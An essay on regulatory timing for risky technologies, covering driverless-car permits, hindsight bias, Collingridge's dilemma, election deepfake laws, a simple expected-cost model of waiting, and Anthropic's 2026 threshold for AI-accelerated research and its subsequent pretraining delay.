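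The freeway restriction looks like a sound precaution. Waymo's 82% figure covers only other roads, and the company says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. The DMV knew that a fault had returned after a repair, and that it occurred where people work on foot beside fast traffic. The DMV was also right not to wait for an injury. A human driver who misses a closure sign usually makes that mistake alone, but every Waymo car runs similar software, so a fault in one can recur across the fleet.

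The Cruise suspension is harder to judge on safety alone, because Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to compare its cars with human drivers. Cruise's failure to disclose that its car had dragged a pedestrian is a better justification, because a regulator that depends on companies' reports cannot let a company keep its permit after omitting the most serious fact about a crash.

The powers that the DMV already had explain its speed better than dread or precaution does. Grok's pictures alarmed many people, and Georgetown's researchers gave good reasons for caution about face searches in 2016, but no agency had a permit to withdraw in either case. But power alone is not enough. Police chiefs could have forbidden arrests based on a face match at any time, and many did not enforce the rules they had. Unlike a police chief, the DMV was restricting someone else's operation, and it would lose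 no fares by doing so.

The same powers can make regulators too cautious. California took six days to close its freeways to Waymo after the Burlingame incident, but more than six months to approve the larger service area. If Waymo's figures hold in the new areas, human drivers there would have about three more injury crashes than Waymo for every million miles driven on city streets. People hurt in the extra crashes can't know that a slow approval contributed, so they are unlikely to complain to the agency.

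## When it is reasonable to wait for more evidence

An agency that acts on every warning will sometimes hold back something useful, such as a self-driving car that crashes less often than human drivers do. Waiting for more evidence can therefore be the right decision, and some of the slow responses in the earlier cases may look like neglect only in hindsight.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something ended tend to think it was easier to predict than it was. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*. Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on it in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence giving the outcome, which was different for each group.

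Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Similarly, students gave a Gurkha victory a 21% chance when they did not know the result and 38% when they had read that the Gurkhas won. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the result to answer as if they didn't, and they still rated that result as too likely.

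People also misremember their own forecasts. Before Richard Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. Afterwards, most of the students overestimated the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened.

A shift like the one in the Gurkha experiment would greatly affect how we judge officials. If a sensible police chief in 2016 thought there was a one-in-three chance that face searches would lead to wrongful arrests, we might now think the chance had been more than half. Dated warnings help somewhat, because a publication date doesn't depend on anyone's memory, but they don't show how convincing a warning was among all the others that arrived that year.

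Once a harm has begun, it is harder to defend inaction by saying that the risk is obvious only in hindsight. Deeptrace had counted more than 14,000 pornographic deepfakes by 2019, so Congress did not have to predict the harm.

### Failed warnings and premature rules

Many warnings are not borne out. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, partly because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce fake news. It released that version in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, but it made some people more sceptical of the next warning.

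Acting on a warning that turns out to be wrong can harm people. In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one. Some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans got the vaccine that autumn. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme in December after some recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine probably caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

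Rules written early may also miss the problem. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them while negotiating the law.

People sometimes adapt without much help from the law. Junk email threatened to make email unusable in the early 2000s, and providers' filters did more to contain it than the 2003 American anti-spam law. But adaptation is least useful to the first victims. Schools may now teach pupils about deepfakes, but those lessons come too late for girls whose classmates have already made deepfakes of them.

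### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. By the time people can see the need, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is expensive, slow and difficult. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from unsurfaced roads the most serious problem and could not have planned for congestion and suburbs that nobody had yet seen.

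Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. He wanted decision-makers to assume they would make mistakes, and to prefer options that let them discover a mistake early and correct it easily. California's permits for driverless cars fit this advice because officials can quickly suspend them. The advice is harder to apply to published deepfake software, since nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

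The dilemma is therefore a reason to act early as well as a reason to wait, because an official who waits learns more but may lose the power to use that knowledge. The dilemma also applies less to harms that people described accurately in advance. For example, Georgetown's researchers foresaw the need for rules on face searches when the rules would have been fairly easy to make.

### AI as a normal technology

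The best-known recent case for patience is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and that controlling it does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as a separate species with its own intelligence and goals.

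Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating the invention of better AI methods from the development of products and their spread through society. Methods can improve quickly, but products develop and spread only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factories took about 40 years to gain the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor expect even longer delays where mistakes are dangerous, since hospitals and other institutions have reasons and legal duties to be careful. Those delays would leave time to observe failures and respond.

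They recommend *resilience*, meaning policies that limit the damage when something goes wrong and help society recover. They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself, by funding research on risks, protecting whistleblowers and collecting incident reports. These steps are useful whichever forecast proves right. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would instead make society more fragile, because so much would depend on those companies' safeguards.

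Anyone who accepts this argument should still want some action, such as police disclosing their face searches and chatbot companies reporting failures. Faster progress in AI models would not directly refute the argument, because its main claim is about how fast people put the models to use.

The argument is weakest for products that can spread without a cautious institution adopting them. A hospital may spend years testing a diagnostic system before using it, but a teenager can start confiding in a chatbot the day they hear about it. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people who try generative AI use it for only a small part of their working time. That is a good reason to expect slow economic change, but a single conversation may be enough to harm a person in crisis.

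### What waiting is worth

A simple calculation shows when patience pays. Suppose that acting now costs *C* and prevents the harm completely. If officials wait, they learn whether the danger is real, which has probability *p*. If it is real, society suffers a loss *L* in the meantime and officials then pay *C* anyway. If it is not, they pay nothing. The expected cost of waiting is *p*(*L* + *C*), so waiting is better only if

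*p*(*L* + *C*) < *C*, or *pL* < (1 − *p*)*C*.

The left side of the second inequality is the expected harm from waiting, and the right side is the expected saving from not acting against a false alarm. With *C* = 10, the largest loss worth risking falls quickly as the danger becomes more likely.

| Probability that the danger is real | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 10 |
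| 90% | about 1.1 |
| 99% | about 0.1 |

If a harm is as likely as not, officials should wait only if the possible loss is no larger than the cost of acting. If it is 90% likely, they should wait only if the loss is no more than about a ninth of that cost. The case for waiting is therefore strong for a speculative danger and very weak for a harm that is already happening.

In the model, acting later costs no more than acting now, an assumption Collingridge would dispute. If the cost rises from 10 to 15 while officials wait, and the risk has a 50% chance of being real, the loss they can tolerate from waiting falls from 10 to 5. If the chance is 90%, waiting is worse even if nobody gets hurt in the meantime, because the expected cost of acting later is 13.5 (90% of 15), compared with 10 for acting now.

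It also assumes that waiting settles the question. Suppose there is only a probability *q* that the evidence arrives, and officials otherwise act at the end of the wait without it. Waiting then pays only if

*pL* < *q*(1 − *p*)*C*.

At even odds and with a one-in-four chance that waiting produces an answer, the tolerable loss from waiting is 2.5 instead of 10. If nobody is collecting evidence, the chance of an answer, *q*, is zero, and no loss from waiting is worth accepting.

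Other omissions are harder to quantify. The model adds costs and losses as if they fell on the same people, although companies often pay *C* while strangers suffer *L*. It treats a death as a loss that enough money could offset. It assumes that a rule works perfectly, which favours acting. It also includes only two choices, although a cheap third option, such as requiring companies to report incidents, might limit the harm and also raise *q*.

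### A test: election deepfakes

Fake videos of politicians are a good test of the argument for waiting, because the warnings were loud and legislators acted before there was much harm. In February 2018, the American law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that deepfakes threatened democracy. Their paper *Deep Fakes* described how a forgery released just before a vote could swing the election.

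Texas passed the first binding measure, which took effect in September 2019, about 18 months after that warning. The law made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election to hurt a candidate or influence the result. California's law, which followed in January 2020, let candidates sue over deceptive audio or video distributed with malice in the 60 days before an election. It exempted satire and was set to expire after three years, but legislators renewed it.

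The first widely reported attempt to deceive voters just before a national election came four years later. In September 2023, two days before Slovakia voted, a fake recording spread in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the election. His party lost, but it is unclear whether it lost many votes because of the recording.

The best-known American case came on January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary. Thousands of voters got a phone call in a fake version of President Joe Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. A political consultant, Steve Kramer, arranged the calls. On February 8, 18 days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone companies, ruled that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial" voice covered voices made by AI. Like California's DMV, the FCC could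 move quickly because it already had the power it needed. It later fined Kramer $6 million, although a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state charges in 2025.

#### The review of 78 deepfakes

The wave of deception that many people expected in 2024 did not arrive. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case from that year in a collection by the magazine *Wired*. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI presenters to avoid government reprisals. For the deceptive cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI, by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost a few hundred dollars at most. They concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply, because people mostly accept false stories that fit what they already believe.

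The review shows that people could make cheap fakes before AI, but it did not measure whether any of the 78 cases changed votes. *Wired* could collect only cases that somebody noticed, so it probably missed many that spread in private messages. Precautions may also have helped, since several AI companies had blocked requests for images of candidates. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, so their review is not independent support for that essay.

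The low harm in 2024 does not show that Texas and California were wrong to act in 2019 either. Judging their decision by what happened later would repeat the mistake Fischhoff described. A narrow law with an expiry date is much easier to correct than a stolen election is to reverse.

The laws that failed in court came later. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a parody video with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then the leading Democratic candidate for president. California's governor promised to make such videos illegal and signed new laws in September. One covered more kinds of content for a longer period and required even parodies to carry a large label. Another made big platforms remove or label deceptive material. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law within weeks, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck down the first law for violating the First Amendment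 and the second for conflicting with Section 230.

California wrote its worse rules after five more years of experience, in response to a single video during a campaign. This resembles the overreaction Weber expects when people rely on recent events. The warning about bad early rules applies at least as well to rules made in a panic.

#### The 2026 midterms

The reassuring evidence from 2024 was soon out of date. Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026) reports that, by one count, spending on these ads in the November 2026 US midterm elections was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies a 2024 total of only about $60,000. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party ran about 90% of the ads.

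Much of the AI use in campaign ads was probably harmless. According to Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026), some campaigns used AI in place of stock footage. Others made deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose that they used it.

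These figures don't prove that the early warnings were right, because spending doesn't show how many voters believed something false. They do show why a finding of little harm should state the period it covers. It was reasonable in 2024 to wait before passing broad bans, but researchers would need to repeat the 2024 review before anyone could reasonably cite it in 2028. They could show voters a sample of the 2026 ads and measure what they believed afterwards, which would cost very little compared with the ads.

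### Waiting for evidence that someone else holds

A demand for more evidence favours inaction, even if it sounds neutral, when the people who have the evidence need not share it. This is true of police departments with records of face searches and chatbot companies with records of harmful answers. Such organisations control *q* in the formula above, and they would also bear much of the cost of a rule. Without any lobbying, they can preserve the case for waiting by withholding their records.

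Even cooperative companies withhold a lot of information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up the development of new models. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since helping rivals move faster would worsen the danger METR was studying, but the redactions still leave legislators to make decisions based on conclusions they cannot check.

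People with access to such evidence can also change their minds quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow the improvement of their models. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he had become convinced of this over the previous few months. In another essay, he wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had recently become "undeniable", citing the hacking abilities of one of his company's own models. A legislator who waited for the same certainty without seeing the company's data would have to wait longer.

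A legislature could postpone a rule for a year on the condition that companies give a regulator specified data during that year. If they did not, the rule would take effect automatically. The regulator could keep commercially sensitive or dangerous details secret. Officials would learn something while they waited, and companies would no longer gain by withholding data. This arrangement would also impose reporting costs on companies whose products turn out to be safe, so it makes most sense for harms that are fairly likely or hard to reverse.

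### Thresholds set in advance

Another answer is to decide beforehand what evidence will be enough. During the swine flu debate of 1976, a public health professor named Russell Alexander asked his fellow advisers when they should switch from planning to vaccinate everyone to stockpiling the vaccine. Nobody gave him a proper answer. The political scientist Richard Neustadt later turned this into a general test, which he and Ernest May called "Alexander's question" in *Thinking in Time* (1986). To apply it, decision-makers state what new information, arriving by when, would change their decision.

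Setting a threshold in advance should help with several of the problems above. People who write down the trigger before an event cannot adjust it to fit the outcome, and an organisation is less likely to get used to warning signs if it has already said which ones count. But the threshold helps only if someone can tell when it has been crossed and crossing it requires action. Anthropic provided a test of both conditions in November 2026.

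#### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because rapid progress could bring every other danger sooner. The company would meet the threshold if its models became able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also meet the threshold if it came to "observe or expect" its AI to improve at double the previous rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the change and further acceleration likely.

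Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a company progressing twice as fast would make an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one. The policy compares this with both the progress expected without much help from AI and the fastest progress sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

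Measuring that is difficult. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated the rate had roughly doubled since October 2025, but with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times. That range includes both a modest speed-up and one well past the threshold.

Anthropic and METR had also read earlier data differently. Anthropic's August risk report said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) states that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking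 the models had not.

The company announced its decision in the filings for its share sale. In the first, on October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before. On November 9 it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it said that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

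Acting on an expectation was sensible, because benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened, and a company that waits for them will always be late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. The filing did not specify which future models Anthropic meant or how much acceleration it expected, and the company's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

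#### What happened next

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, the company plans to do ambitious research on security, record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for threats, and test its models' behaviour more systematically. It also plans to publish its progress and have at least one outside expert review it. The policy separately makes recommendations for the whole industry, including security strong enough to resist most well-funded attackers, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them on its own.

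An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar promises.

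This reasoning underlies the competition table, and it may well be correct. It also means that a voluntary threshold is least reliable when competition is most intense, when people most need it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated definition of this threshold among the policy changes since the previous report, and the company met the threshold a few months later.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his statement, which says that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights. The statement does not mention the threshold, so the delay may be unrelated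 to it. Amodei also promised an experimental 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it to improve later models, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a pause in AI research, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research would continue. A 14-day wait for every new model would do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

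These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they are consistent with Amodei's claim. A six-week delay can greatly affect a company's position in the race while barely changing when the danger arrives. The delay may also have hurt the company less than it feared, at least with investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, although one day's trading is weak evidence of how much a longer delay would hurt the company.

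Amodei wants the law to go further. He proposes that the government be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, and that every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Lifland supports both ideas but expects disputes over blocking, because nobody can yet measure a new model's risk well enough to settle them. A regulator could enforce a waiting period more easily, because it would need to check dates rather than forecast risk. Lifland's group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and it recommends a longer wait.
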